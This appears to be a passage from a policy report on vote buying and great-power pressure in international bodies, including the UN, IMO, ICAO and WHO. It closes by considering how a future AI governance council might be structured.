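Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, avoided much of this problem. Ten of the Council's fifteen members hold their seats for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A temporary member's vote therefore gains and then loses its value on known dates, whether or not the country's relations with Washington have changed. They studied American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and found that, on average, a country received 59 per cent more American aid and 8 per cent more UN development aid while it sat on the Council.

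The researchers considered two innocent explanations for the extra aid. A seat on the Security Council might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country that was becoming more prominent might win both a seat and more aid. In either case, aid should have stayed high after the country left the Council, but it rose sharply in the year of the country's election and fell back almost immediately after its term. Aid also rose more in years of major diplomatic events, which a country cannot foresee when it stands for election. Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports that the study found an increase of 166 per cent in the Council's busiest periods. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

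This is strong evidence that the United States pays temporary members for something, but the economists measured aid, not how the members voted. They also cite a calculation that each temporary member has less than 0.2 per cent of the voting power in the Council, against 19.6 per cent for each permanent member. Temporary members' votes may still be worth buying, because the calculation covers only the chance of deciding the result, and a government that wants support for a war may also want a large majority. The United States has also punished a temporary member, cutting Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991.

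*Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines actual Council votes from 1960 to 2015. The United States favoured its allies through direct aid, and countries that the American public trusted less through the IMF, where voters at home were less likely to notice. A study of direct aid alone would therefore miss part of the payment.

Giving aid also seems to help countries win these seats. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that give more aid are more likely to be elected.

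### American aid and Assembly votes

In 1983 Congress explicitly linked US aid to votes in the UN General Assembly. It restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the United States and ordered an annual report on how each member voted (Rose 2018, *Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes*). It removed the restriction in 1990 but kept the report.

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that it does. The effect came mainly from general budget support and untied grants. This makes sense, since a government can spend such money as it likes, whereas a donor's vaccination programme mostly benefits people who have no say in how their ambassador votes. The researchers found no similar pattern for aid from the other members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

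Democracies support the United States on important Assembly votes more often than other countries do. In *Democracy and multilateralism* (2015), Carter and Stone asked whether shared views or American pressure explained this. Comparing aid with votes cannot answer the question, because each side anticipates the other. A recipient considers whether Washington will really punish it, and Washington considers whether punishing it is worthwhile. Carter and Stone built a statistical model of both decisions to estimate what a government would prefer, how vulnerable it is, and how credible the American threat is. In an earlier version, *Sincere or Strategic?* (2010), they concluded that linking aid to votes does lead recipients to vote strategically, so shared views are not the whole explanation.

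These conclusions depend heavily on the model. Chiou, Hug and Høyland repeated earlier analysis in an incomplete 2019 draft, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, and reported that some of the published findings probably came from a misspecified model. The argument is also older than the American law. The 2020 version of their paper cites 1964 work by Hayward Alker, who found that American aid had affected votes on some subjects, including Beijing's admission.

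Studies also disagree because they count votes differently. For 2016 the State Department marked only 14 of 99 Assembly votes as important, and a donor has little reason to spend money on the other 85. Abstentions are a bigger problem, because the United States may have paid for an abstention or the delegate may have had other reasons for it. Rose shows that if an abstention or absence on an important vote counts as "not opposed", most American aid went to countries that sided with Washington well over half the time. If it counts as opposition, much of the aid went to countries that sided with Washington less than half the time.

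Small states also change their votes for reasons unrelated to money. *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* links inconsistent voting to dependence on aid, but also to a lack of diplomats. A government with few staff cannot work out a position on every resolution, so it often abstains or stays away at first and takes a side later, which could look much like vote buying in a data set.

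Rose reads the newer studies as showing that the United States uses aid sparingly but effectively to influence the votes it cares about. That seems right, though the evidence is stronger for the Security Council than for the General Assembly, because researchers can use the timing of a country's term on the Council to distinguish aid given for votes from aid given to friendly countries.

### Whaling votes and Chinese finance

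Supporters and opponents of whaling both recruited new members to the International Whaling Commission to gain votes. Any state can join, each member has one vote, and lifting the Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling requires a three-quarters majority. Japan, which wanted to lift the ban, encouraged Caribbean, Pacific and West African states to join, and many of these states received Japanese fisheries aid. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official said publicly that aid was one of Japan's main ways of winning support, although the government denied buying votes. Landlocked states joined on both sides.

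The political scientists Strand and Tuman found in 2012 that recipients of Japanese aid were more likely to vote with Japan. But if Japan chose which states to recruit, some of them may already have agreed with it. The campaign brought Japan a symbolic victory in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration criticizing the ban, but that majority was too small to lift it. Japan lost another vote on resuming whaling in 2018, by 41 to 27, and left the following year.

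Dreher and another group of researchers studied Chinese projects in Africa between 2000 and 2013. Governments that voted with China more often in the General Assembly received more of its aid on generous terms, while economic interests better explained where China made its more commercial loans. Researchers have found a similar pattern among Western donors. The African findings are evidence that China favours governments that vote with it, but not that the money changed their votes. Much Chinese finance also consists of loans for particular projects. If the American pattern holds elsewhere, these loans should influence votes less than cash that a government can spend freely.

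### The Jerusalem vote of December 2017

Researchers usually have to infer pressure from aid figures, but in December 2017 the United States applied it in public. After President Trump recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital, all fourteen other members of the Security Council supported a draft resolution against the decision. The United States vetoed it, and the matter went to the General Assembly. Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against him there, and his ambassador, Nikki Haley, said she would take down their names.

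On 21 December the Assembly declared such changes to Jerusalem's status "null and void" by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Overwhelmingly Adopts Resolution Asking Nations Not to Locate Diplomatic Missions*. Turkey's foreign minister told the meeting that it was unethical to think members' votes were for sale. Guatemala, Honduras, Togo and four Pacific island states joined the United States and Israel in voting no. The UN General Assembly's *Status of Jerusalem* (2017) lists another 21 members as not voting. Even if they and all the abstaining states had voted no, the resolution would have had a simple majority, by 128 to 65.

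The Monkey Cage's *Did Trump try to lose today's United Nations vote on Israel?* (2017), a political scientist's analysis written on the day of the vote, compared how each country voted with its record on sixteen earlier votes about the Palestinians. Most governments voted as they usually did. The Philippines, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Jamaica and Fiji abstained although they had almost never sided with Israel, so Trump's threat to cut aid may have influenced them. Countries that received significant American aid were somewhat more likely to abstain, stay away or vote no, but the amount of aid made no difference.

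The threat also pushed some governments away from the American position. Canada apparently moved from a no to an abstention to avoid looking like an American puppet, and western European governments found it almost impossible to abstain. Private pressure might have won the same abstentions without these losses. But a public threat appealed to Trump's supporters, many of whom disliked both the UN and foreign aid.

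The administration began to retreat within hours, according to an Associated Press report on VINnews. Guttman's *Despite Threat, Trump Budget Keeps Aid To Countries Against Jerusalem Move* reported that the administration's next budget request contained no aid cuts based on the vote. Many of the largest recipients, such as Egypt and Pakistan, received aid for strategic reasons that had not changed, so cutting it would have hurt the United States as well.

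### The shipping vote of October 2025

Eight years later, American pressure helped to stop a binding decision. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had drafted a Net-Zero Framework that would limit greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. In April 2025 its members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. That was 80 per cent of the yes and no votes, above the two-thirds majority that formal adoption would require in October.

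Before the October meeting, Washington told governments to reject the framework or face tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies, according to the Reuters report *US warns countries to reject marine emissions deal or face tariffs* (Baird Maritime). Three cabinet secretaries also published a list of possible penalties. *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) cites interviews with nine diplomats who described more personal threats. By their account, American officials told the Philippines that its sailors could lose the right to go ashore in American ports and told a Jamaican negotiator that he would never enter the United States again. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from European officials. The administration denied the personal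 threats but did not deny working to defeat the framework. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he had spoken to officials in about twenty countries.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). If four supporters had voted no, it would have failed on a tie. Adjournment also let hesitant governments avoid American retaliation without voting against a climate measure they had approved in April. The campaign group Seas At Risk notes in *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* that some governments that backed the delay or abstained did not oppose the framework.

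It is harder to say how many votes the threats changed. China, India and Panama supported the framework in April but voted for the delay in October, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus switched to abstaining. China is not a small state that depends on American goodwill, and Greece, Cyprus and Japan have large shipping industries that would have paid the new charges. Some Pacific island states moved towards the framework despite the pressure. Researchers at University College London considered American and Saudi pressure central but found the full shift "difficult to decompose", according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*. The margin was narrow, though, so the threats could have decided the result by changing only a few votes.

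### What happened to the framework in 2026

In spring 2026 the IMO agreed to consider alternatives without a carbon price. A State Department statement, *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), presented this as an American success. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the Net-Zero Framework then came through a round of talks in September largely intact.

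When the IMO's environment committee met again in December, most members, including China, the EU, Brazil and small island states, still backed the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But they did not reconvene the adjourned session or put the framework to a vote. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification.

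The committee instead approved the outline of a weaker text as the basis for further talks. The framework had set two levels of emissions targets. The outline has a single level, which would be split into two at an unspecified date and at unspecified levels. It would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Under the framework, the companies would have paid into a fund that helped developing countries. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes.

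Talks resume in April 2027, and the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with a first compliance year in 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The United States and its allies won a one-year delay by vote in 2025, then won another delay and a weaker draft without a vote in 2026.

### Why pressure worked on shipping

The most obvious difference between the two cases is the margin of the vote. No realistic number of abstentions could have defeated the Jerusalem resolution, so a government that gave in to the United States would have angered its other partners without changing the result. At the IMO, the United States needed to win over far fewer states, and each one could have affected the result.

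The decisions also had different legal effects. The Assembly's resolution was a recommendation, and the United States moved its embassy anyway. The shipping framework could have become binding through "tacit acceptance", which BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, explains as a procedure in which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. The United States could have objected for itself, but foreign ships carry nearly all its seaborne trade, and most of them would still have had to comply. The United States therefore had much more reason to spend money and goodwill on winning this vote than the Assembly's. This is probably part of the explanation, but a binding rule also matters more to its supporters, so binding force alone does not make threats more effective.

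States also had stronger reasons to resist pressure over Jerusalem than over the charge on ships' fuel. Jerusalem mattered greatly to voters in many countries, and the Arab and Islamic groups had common positions that their members could not easily abandon. The fuel charge had fewer passionate defenders outside the islands threatened by rising seas, and it would have raised transport costs for almost everyone. The United States could also tie its threats more closely to the subject by targeting port access and shore leave, which matter a great deal to countries with many ships or sailors. By October 2025 Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world, so governments had better reason to believe his threats than in 2017.

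Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that a major power is most likely to change a result when the vote is close, other governments are undecided, and it can ask them to delay a proposal rather than reject it. A threat to leave the organization, such as the one the United States made over postal rates, puts pressure on all members at once.

### Chips, training and access to models

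In an AI body, the leading countries could offer things that most members lack. In its 2024 plan for AI capacity-building, China promised developing countries ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications, with support from federal lenders. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. The published conditions for the chip sales concerned security and reporting, and neither the Chinese plan nor Trump's order made the offer depend on votes in an international organization.

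Governments could nevertheless use the same goods to influence votes, especially goods they can withdraw. A supplier can cut off access to a model over the internet, or to computing power in a foreign data centre, at any time. A donor cannot take back a course once the students have finished it, or a model once a government has downloaded a copy. Chips fall in between, since the buyer keeps them but will want replacements within a few years.

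Buying votes with chips need not take many of them. In a body with the UN's membership, the United States and China would together need 63 allies to block a two-thirds majority. Giving each ally a thousand advanced chips would take 63,000, fewer than the 70,000 that the Commerce Department approved for the two Gulf companies. Many small states lack the electricity or engineers to run a thousand such chips, so a donor might do better to offer them time on its own machines. It could also cut off their access after a vote it disliked.

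Such threats would be less effective when the two countries disagreed, since a small state could turn to the other one. If both wanted to defeat the same limit on frontier AI, a small state that supported it would have few other places to get advanced chips.

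## ICAO: an equal Assembly and a Council weighted toward aviation powers

Winning over dozens of governments before every vote is slow and expensive. States with a lot at stake in a technology may prefer to leave technical decisions to a smaller body where they can count on a seat. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has divided its work this way since the 1940s. Its 193 members have equal votes in the Assembly, but a Council of 40 adopts the safety standards for international flight. The Assembly fills part of the Council with the leading aviation states.

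### Three groups of Council members

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, gives every member one vote in the Assembly (Article 48). The Assembly meets at least once every three years, approves the budget and elects the Council. The Council meets in Montreal for much of the year. Only Council members vote in it, but under Article 53 other states may join the discussion of any question that especially affects them.

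Article 50 requires the Assembly to "give adequate representation" on the Council to three groups of states: those "of chief importance in air transport"; those not already included that contribute most to the facilities for international air navigation, such as air traffic control and radio beacons; and those whose election ensures that every major region has a seat. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists ten states in the first group: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

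The Convention does not define "chief importance", and ICAO does not measure it. According to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), each candidate decides which group to stand in, and the Assembly then votes by secret ballot. China stood in the second group from 1974 to 2001 and moved to the first in 2004. India, one of the world's largest aviation markets, sits in the second group. The United Arab Emirates, which has the world's busiest airport for international passengers, sits in the third.

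The Assembly also decides how many seats each group gets. The table shows how that division has changed and how many Council members it takes to block a safety standard, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council.

| Elections | Council seats | Chief importance | Facilities | Geography | Votes needed to block a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1959 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 1962–1971 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
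| 1974–1977 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1980–2001 | 33 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 2004–2019 | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2025 | 36 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Since November 2026 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 14 |

The last row counts the four newest seats in the third group, as the Council recommended doing until the next regular election, in 2028. In 1950 and 1953 the Assembly skipped the three-part election because there were no more candidates than seats.

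In 1947 the first group had just enough seats to block a standard without help. It lost that ability in 1962, and today the other thirty members could adopt a standard over the objections of all ten aviation powers. The ten still have a considerable advantage in the Council, where they hold a quarter of the votes, compared with about 5 per cent in the Assembly.

### How a safety standard takes effect

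In March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board, and searchers did not know where to look. ICAO's members responded with a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, wherever air traffic controllers do not already receive positions that often.

A proposal of this kind goes first to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. Its members are individual experts, whom states nominate and the Council appoints. Article 56 requires them to have suitable qualifications and experience in aeronautics. The commission started with twelve members and now has 21, after an amendment that the UK government (2022) published with its ratification papers. BPK's *Perpres Nomor 47 Tahun 2018* (2018), an Indonesian decree, includes an explanatory note that justifies the larger commission on the grounds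 that more members bring more kinds of operational experience.

The commission reviews a draft, asks all member states for comments, reviews it again and sends a recommendation to the Council. States outside the Council can therefore influence a standard while experts are still working on it. Under Article 57, any member state may also take part in the commission's technical subcommissions.

The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015. Article 90 requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council, which meant 24 of 36 members at the time and means 27 of 40 today. The Council then sends the standard to every member. It takes effect after three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. That majority is now 97 of 193 members, and apparently no standard has ever met with that much disapproval. So 27 states, 14 per cent of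 the membership, can set a standard for all members unless a majority objects.

A government that cannot comply with a standard can opt out under Article 38 by notifying ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice, within 60 days if the Council has amended an existing standard. But Article 33 obliges other countries to recognize a state's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline can lose its foreign routes if its government opts out. States cannot depart from ICAO's rules of flight over the high seas, under Article 12.

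### Amending the Convention

The Council cannot amend the Convention. Under Article 94, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by as many states as the Assembly specifies, which must be at least two-thirds of the members. It applies only to the states that ratify it. When governments do nothing, it is therefore harder for an amendment to take effect but easier for a safety standard to do so.

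Amendments take much longer than Council standards. The Assembly approved the enlargement of the Council from 36 to 40 in October 2016 and required 128 ratifications. Argentina ratified in 2018 and Albania in 2024, according to *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database. Ecuador provided the 128th ratification, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation*, and the amendment took effect on 12 June 2026, almost ten years after the vote. The previous enlargement, from 33 to 36, took twelve years. By contrast, the Council adopted the tracking standard twenty months after flight 370 disappeared, and then gave airlines three years to prepare. Part of the delay over the amendments must be lack of interest, since few parliaments would treat four more Council seats as urgent.

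The Assembly filled the new seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). TRT Haber's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* reports that 158 states voted.

Article 94 also lets the Assembly provide that any state that fails to ratify an amendment by a deadline ceases to be a member, if the Assembly thinks the amendment is important enough. Two-thirds of the Assembly, where each state has one vote, could therefore force a large state to accept an amendment or leave, if enough states ratified it.

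### How Russia lost its seat

At every election from 2004 to 2019, the same eleven states stood for the eleven seats in the first group, and the Assembly elected them all. Russia, one of the eleven, lost its seat in 2022, seven months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

A candidate needs the votes of a majority of the states that vote, even if unopposed. Each state may vote for as many candidates as there are seats. With eleven candidates for eleven seats, a government could support all of them, or oppose Russia just by leaving Russia's name unmarked.

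| Ballot | Russia's votes | Votes needed | Fewest votes for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, October 2022 | 80 | 86 | 147 |
| First group, 27 September 2025 | 87 | 93 | 154 (United Kingdom) |
| Second group, 27 September 2025 | 62 | 93 | 150 (Argentina) |
| Third group, 30 September 2025 | 63 | 92 | 139 (Belize) |

The figures for 2022 come from FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, and those for 2025 from the minutes of ICAO's Assembly. Russia was six votes short in the first group both times. Its support then dropped by 25 votes in one morning in 2025, probably because the second group had thirteen candidates for twelve seats. A government that voted for Russia therefore had to leave out at least one other country.

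Six members could not vote that morning because they had not paid their dues. If all six had voted for Russia, it would still have fallen short, with 93 votes out of 190 and 96 needed.

Governments disagreed about what the vote meant. In 2022 Russia's delegate called it "a purely political step" unrelated to his country's position in aviation, NDTV reported. After the 2025 vote, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Oleksii Kuleba, said that a country that flies uncertified aircraft and interferes with GPS cannot help to govern aviation, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025). His complaints concern air safety, but they are about Russia's conduct rather than its importance to aviation, which is hard to dispute because Russia still has the world's largest territory and controls important routes between Europe and Asia. The Assembly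 could leave Russia off the Council anyway, because Article 50 asks for "adequate representation" of the leading aviation states as a group and does not entitle any one of them to a seat.

Russia also asked for another vote under Rule 60 of the Assembly's procedure, which provides that "there shall be another ballot" if fewer candidates win a majority than there are seats. ICAO's legal director replied that the rule refers to unsuccessful "Contracting States" in the plural, whereas only one state had failed, and that the Assembly did not have to fill all eleven of the group's seats because eleven was a maximum. Russia had a fair case on the wording alone, since rules written in the plural usually cover a single instance too. But with one candidate left, its reading could have kept the Assembly voting until either the majority or Russia gave up. Russia appealed to the Assembly, which rejected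 the appeal by a show of hands. Members then moved the empty seat to the third group, as they had in 2022, even though they had described the 2022 move as an exception that set no precedent.

So the Assembly, where each state has one vote, decided both who sat on the Council and how to interpret the election rules. Russia remains a member of ICAO, votes in the Assembly and has the same obligations as before, but it has no vote when the Council adopts standards. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported, citing Ukraine's foreign ministry, that Russia did not stand for the four new seats in 2026.

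The secret ballot may also have mattered. A government that sells its vote at ICAO or gives in to a threat can still vote as it likes, because the other side cannot check how it voted.

### Who would count as an AI power

ICAO already deals with AI in aviation. At a conference in November 2026, its members asked it for guidance on AI that would match the rules to the risks and keep human oversight, according to Gibertini (2026), in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*. A general AI body could copy ICAO's structure, but WAICO has not, because its council includes every member.

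Such a body would not need an official ranking of AI powers, because the assembly would choose them by vote. The lack of a fixed ranking may be why ICAO's formula has lasted, while the court plan of 1907, which set each country's rank in advance, failed. The Chicago Convention does not name the leading states, which must seek election by the other members every three years. The method also adapts to change, as when China moved up in 2004.

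The system has worked smoothly partly because governments mostly agreed on who the aviation powers were. No twelfth state has stood in the first group since 2004. In AI, candidates could cite very different measures of importance. Computing power would favour the United States and China, but South Korea could point to its memory chips and the Netherlands to the machines that print advanced processors. Taiwan, if admitted, would also have a strong claim. If the assembly accepted all these claims, the first group might well have ten members, most of them without frontier AI.

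### Two powers instead of ten

Suppose the first group had only two members, the United States and China, in a council of 40. They would need twelve allies to block a standard, far fewer than the 63 needed in the full assembly, but they could still be outvoted. Two states can block a two-thirds vote by themselves only in a council of five members or fewer.

A treaty could protect the leading states further by requiring a separate majority within the first group. This would protect the aviation powers collectively. In a group of ten, for example, six members would have to agree, so no single state could block a standard. But if the group were only the United States and China, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto, as the permanent members do in the Security Council.

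If the United States and China agreed with each other, ICAO's procedure would be more useful to them for making rules than for blocking them. If they found 25 supporters on the council, their standard would take effect unless 97 governments objected in time. Many small states lack the staff to study a technical text in three months, so 97 objections would be hard to gather even if most of these states disliked the standard.

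States with small airlines elect the aviation powers to the ICAO Council. In September 2025 China received 165 of 184 votes and the United States 156. Two months later the United States lost the UN General Assembly's vote on military AI by a large margin. Evidently most governments can oppose American policy and still want the United States on a technical council, and there is no obvious reason they would feel differently about a council for AI.

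The aviation powers have accepted a Council that could outvote them, probably because all its members want aircraft to land safely and a bad standard would also harm each member's own airlines and passengers. A limit on training frontier models would fall mainly on companies in two countries. The other 38 members of an AI council would therefore have less reason to hold back from outvoting those two states, so the two would have more reason to want a guarantee against it.

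Russia's defeat shows that the United States and China could also be voted off a council. ICAO can write standards for the world's airlines with ten of the eleven aviation powers on its Council. But if a majority refused the United States or China a seat on an AI council because of a war or a trade dispute, the council would be making rules for frontier models without one of their two main producers. A treaty could guarantee both countries seats, but the other members would have to ratify a privilege that no state has at ICAO.

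## The World Health Assembly and the Pandemic Agreement

ICAO leaves its safety standards to a council of 40. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the rules are made by an assembly in which every member has one vote. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic treaty without the United States, then the WHO's largest funder and home to many companies that develop vaccines. More than eighteen months later, no country has been able to sign it, because the members still disagree about its most important part.

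### Treaties, regulations and recommendations

The WHO's constitution gives the Assembly rule-making powers of very different strength.

| Decision | Majority | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Article 19) | Two-thirds | Only states that ratify it | Tobacco convention of 2003 |
| Regulations (Articles 21 and 22) | Simple majority | All members except those that reject them in time | International Health Regulations |
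| Recommendation (Article 23) | Simple majority | Nobody | Code on marketing baby formula, 1981 |

*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) reproduces the voting clauses of the WHO Constitution. Article 60 lists treaties among the questions that need a two-thirds majority. It does not list regulations, so a simple majority can adopt them. The Assembly therefore needs more votes for a treaty, which binds no state until that state ratifies it, than for regulations, which bind every member that stays silent. The higher threshold fits the wider scope of treaties, which can deal with anything in the WHO's field. Article 21 confines regulations to a few technical subjects, such as quarantine, the names of diseases and the labelling of medicines. Members may refuse a treaty, but they must decide within eighteen months and explain any refusal.

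### Virus samples and vaccines

During COVID-19, governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty. At a special session in December 2021, the Assembly set up a negotiating body open to all members, which worked by consensus.

The hardest dispute was over what countries should get in return for sharing pathogens. To develop a vaccine against a new virus, a company needs a sample of the virus or its genetic sequence. Many samples come from developing countries, while most of the companies are in rich countries, India or China. Rich countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and African governments complained that they shared their pathogens and got little back. Indonesia had made the same complaint in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples abroad.

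Developing countries wanted a legal guarantee of vaccines in return for pathogen samples, and the technology to make vaccines themselves. Countries with large drug industries, including the United States, Switzerland and several EU members, wanted fast access to samples and opposed compulsory transfers of technology. The delegates worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to a WHO draft of May 2024, and missed their deadline that month.

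On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered American diplomats to stop negotiating the agreement, but the other countries carried on. Technology transfer was the last point in dispute, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), and on the final day delegates negotiated for more than 24 hours without a break. The agreed text, in WHO (2025), is timed 1.57 a.m. on 16 April. It commits countries to promoting transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". So the countries with drug industries kept transfers voluntary, although they would have been heavily outnumbered in a vote.

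### The vote of 19 May 2025

Most governments hoped the Assembly would adopt the treaty by consensus. But Slovakia, whose prime minister, Robert Fico, is sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a vote in the committee that considered the text first. By a show of hands, 124 members voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Another 46 were absent, according to *WHO* (2025), a report from Geneva by the campaign group Third World Network. The United States sent no delegation.

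The treaty needed 83 votes, two-thirds of the 124 that counted. Even if all 57 abstaining and absent members had voted no, it would have passed with 68.5 per cent. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists the abstaining states as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Third World Network, citing unnamed sources, lists Guatemala instead of Egypt. Egypt seems more likely, because its delegate complained after the count that members should have reached consensus rather than voted.

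The governments that abstained gave different reasons. Slovakia called the treaty "legally incomplete" without its annex and said that the negotiators had ignored proposals to protect national sovereignty. Italy also cited sovereignty. Poland had not finished its domestic review, Bulgaria and Israel had concerns about the annex, and Paraguay wanted clearer rules on responsibilities and money. Russia said that some countries had tried to use the talks to promote their own industries. Iran objected that the treaty had no binding commitments on access to medicines or on technology.

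The Netherlands and Jamaica had both welcomed the text before they abstained. The Dutch delegate, Roland Driece, had co-chaired the talks until 2024 (Cullinan, 2025, *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*). Five of the eleven countries that abstained were EU members, although the EU had been one of the treaty's strongest advocates.

### What the treaty asks of its parties

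The treaty's best-known promise is to share vaccines, tests and drugs during a pandemic. Under Article 12, each "participating manufacturer" would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. But this duty would come from a contract between the company and the WHO, and the treaty leaves the annex to define which companies take part.

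Other clauses leave governments a lot of discretion. Each party must "consider" reserving some of its vaccine purchases for countries in need, and the parties must strengthen financing "to the extent feasible". The WHO cannot order a country to change its laws, impose a lockdown or require vaccination. Firstpost notes that states would face no penalties for failing to carry out the treaty.

Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will run it, with one vote for each party. The EU can cast the votes of all its member states that have joined. Schouten and colleagues report that the EU threatened to walk out of the talks if a state had to be accredited and present for its vote to count. The final text has no such condition.

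This could give the EU considerable power. If consensus fails, amendments need three-quarters of the votes, so the EU's 27 votes could block an amendment if no more than 107 parties voted. The United States would have no vote if it stayed outside the agreement.

### The unfinished annex

The negotiators had left the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) for a later annex. Under Article 31, states can sign the treaty only after the Assembly adopts the annex. As of early December 2026, the treaty therefore has no signatures or ratifications. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

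A working group began work on the annex in July 2025 but missed its deadline of May 2026. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Nine rounds of talks have ended without agreement. After the latest, in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the group, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members aim to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, two years after they adopted the treaty.

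The main dispute is about when a company takes on obligations. African countries have proposed a "federated" system in which countries or regions keep the samples and data. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept the terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's "hybrid" system would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes of access. Both proposals include binding contracts, but Buder explains that the EU and other industrialized countries oppose imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research. They argue that this would slow research, burden small companies and encourage firms to get their data elsewhere.

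The last of these arguments bears directly on the developing countries' bargaining power, because a company that can download a virus's sequence from an open database has less reason to sign a contract. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Pakistan answered in November that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it under agreed rules. It added that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they get in return. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) makes the related objection that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while leaving companies free to decide whether to join.

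The WHO's constitution does not require consensus on the annex. More than 80 states, most of them developing countries, had proposed draft contracts by December 2025. They would need nearly 130 votes if every member took part, fewer if some abstained, and might well find them. But they have good reason to keep negotiating, because countries with drug industries could refuse to ratify the treaty if outvoted, and their companies might refuse the contracts. Japan warned in 2025 that without industry's support the treaty would be "a castle in the air".

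### The United States leaves the WHO

The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it paid its dues for the current year in full. The reservation appears in an American edition of the *WHO constitution* (1946). Trump gave notice in 2020, but his successor, Joe Biden, cancelled it before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, roughly $260 million, so it had arguably not met Congress's condition. The WHO had no way to collect the money or keep the United States in.

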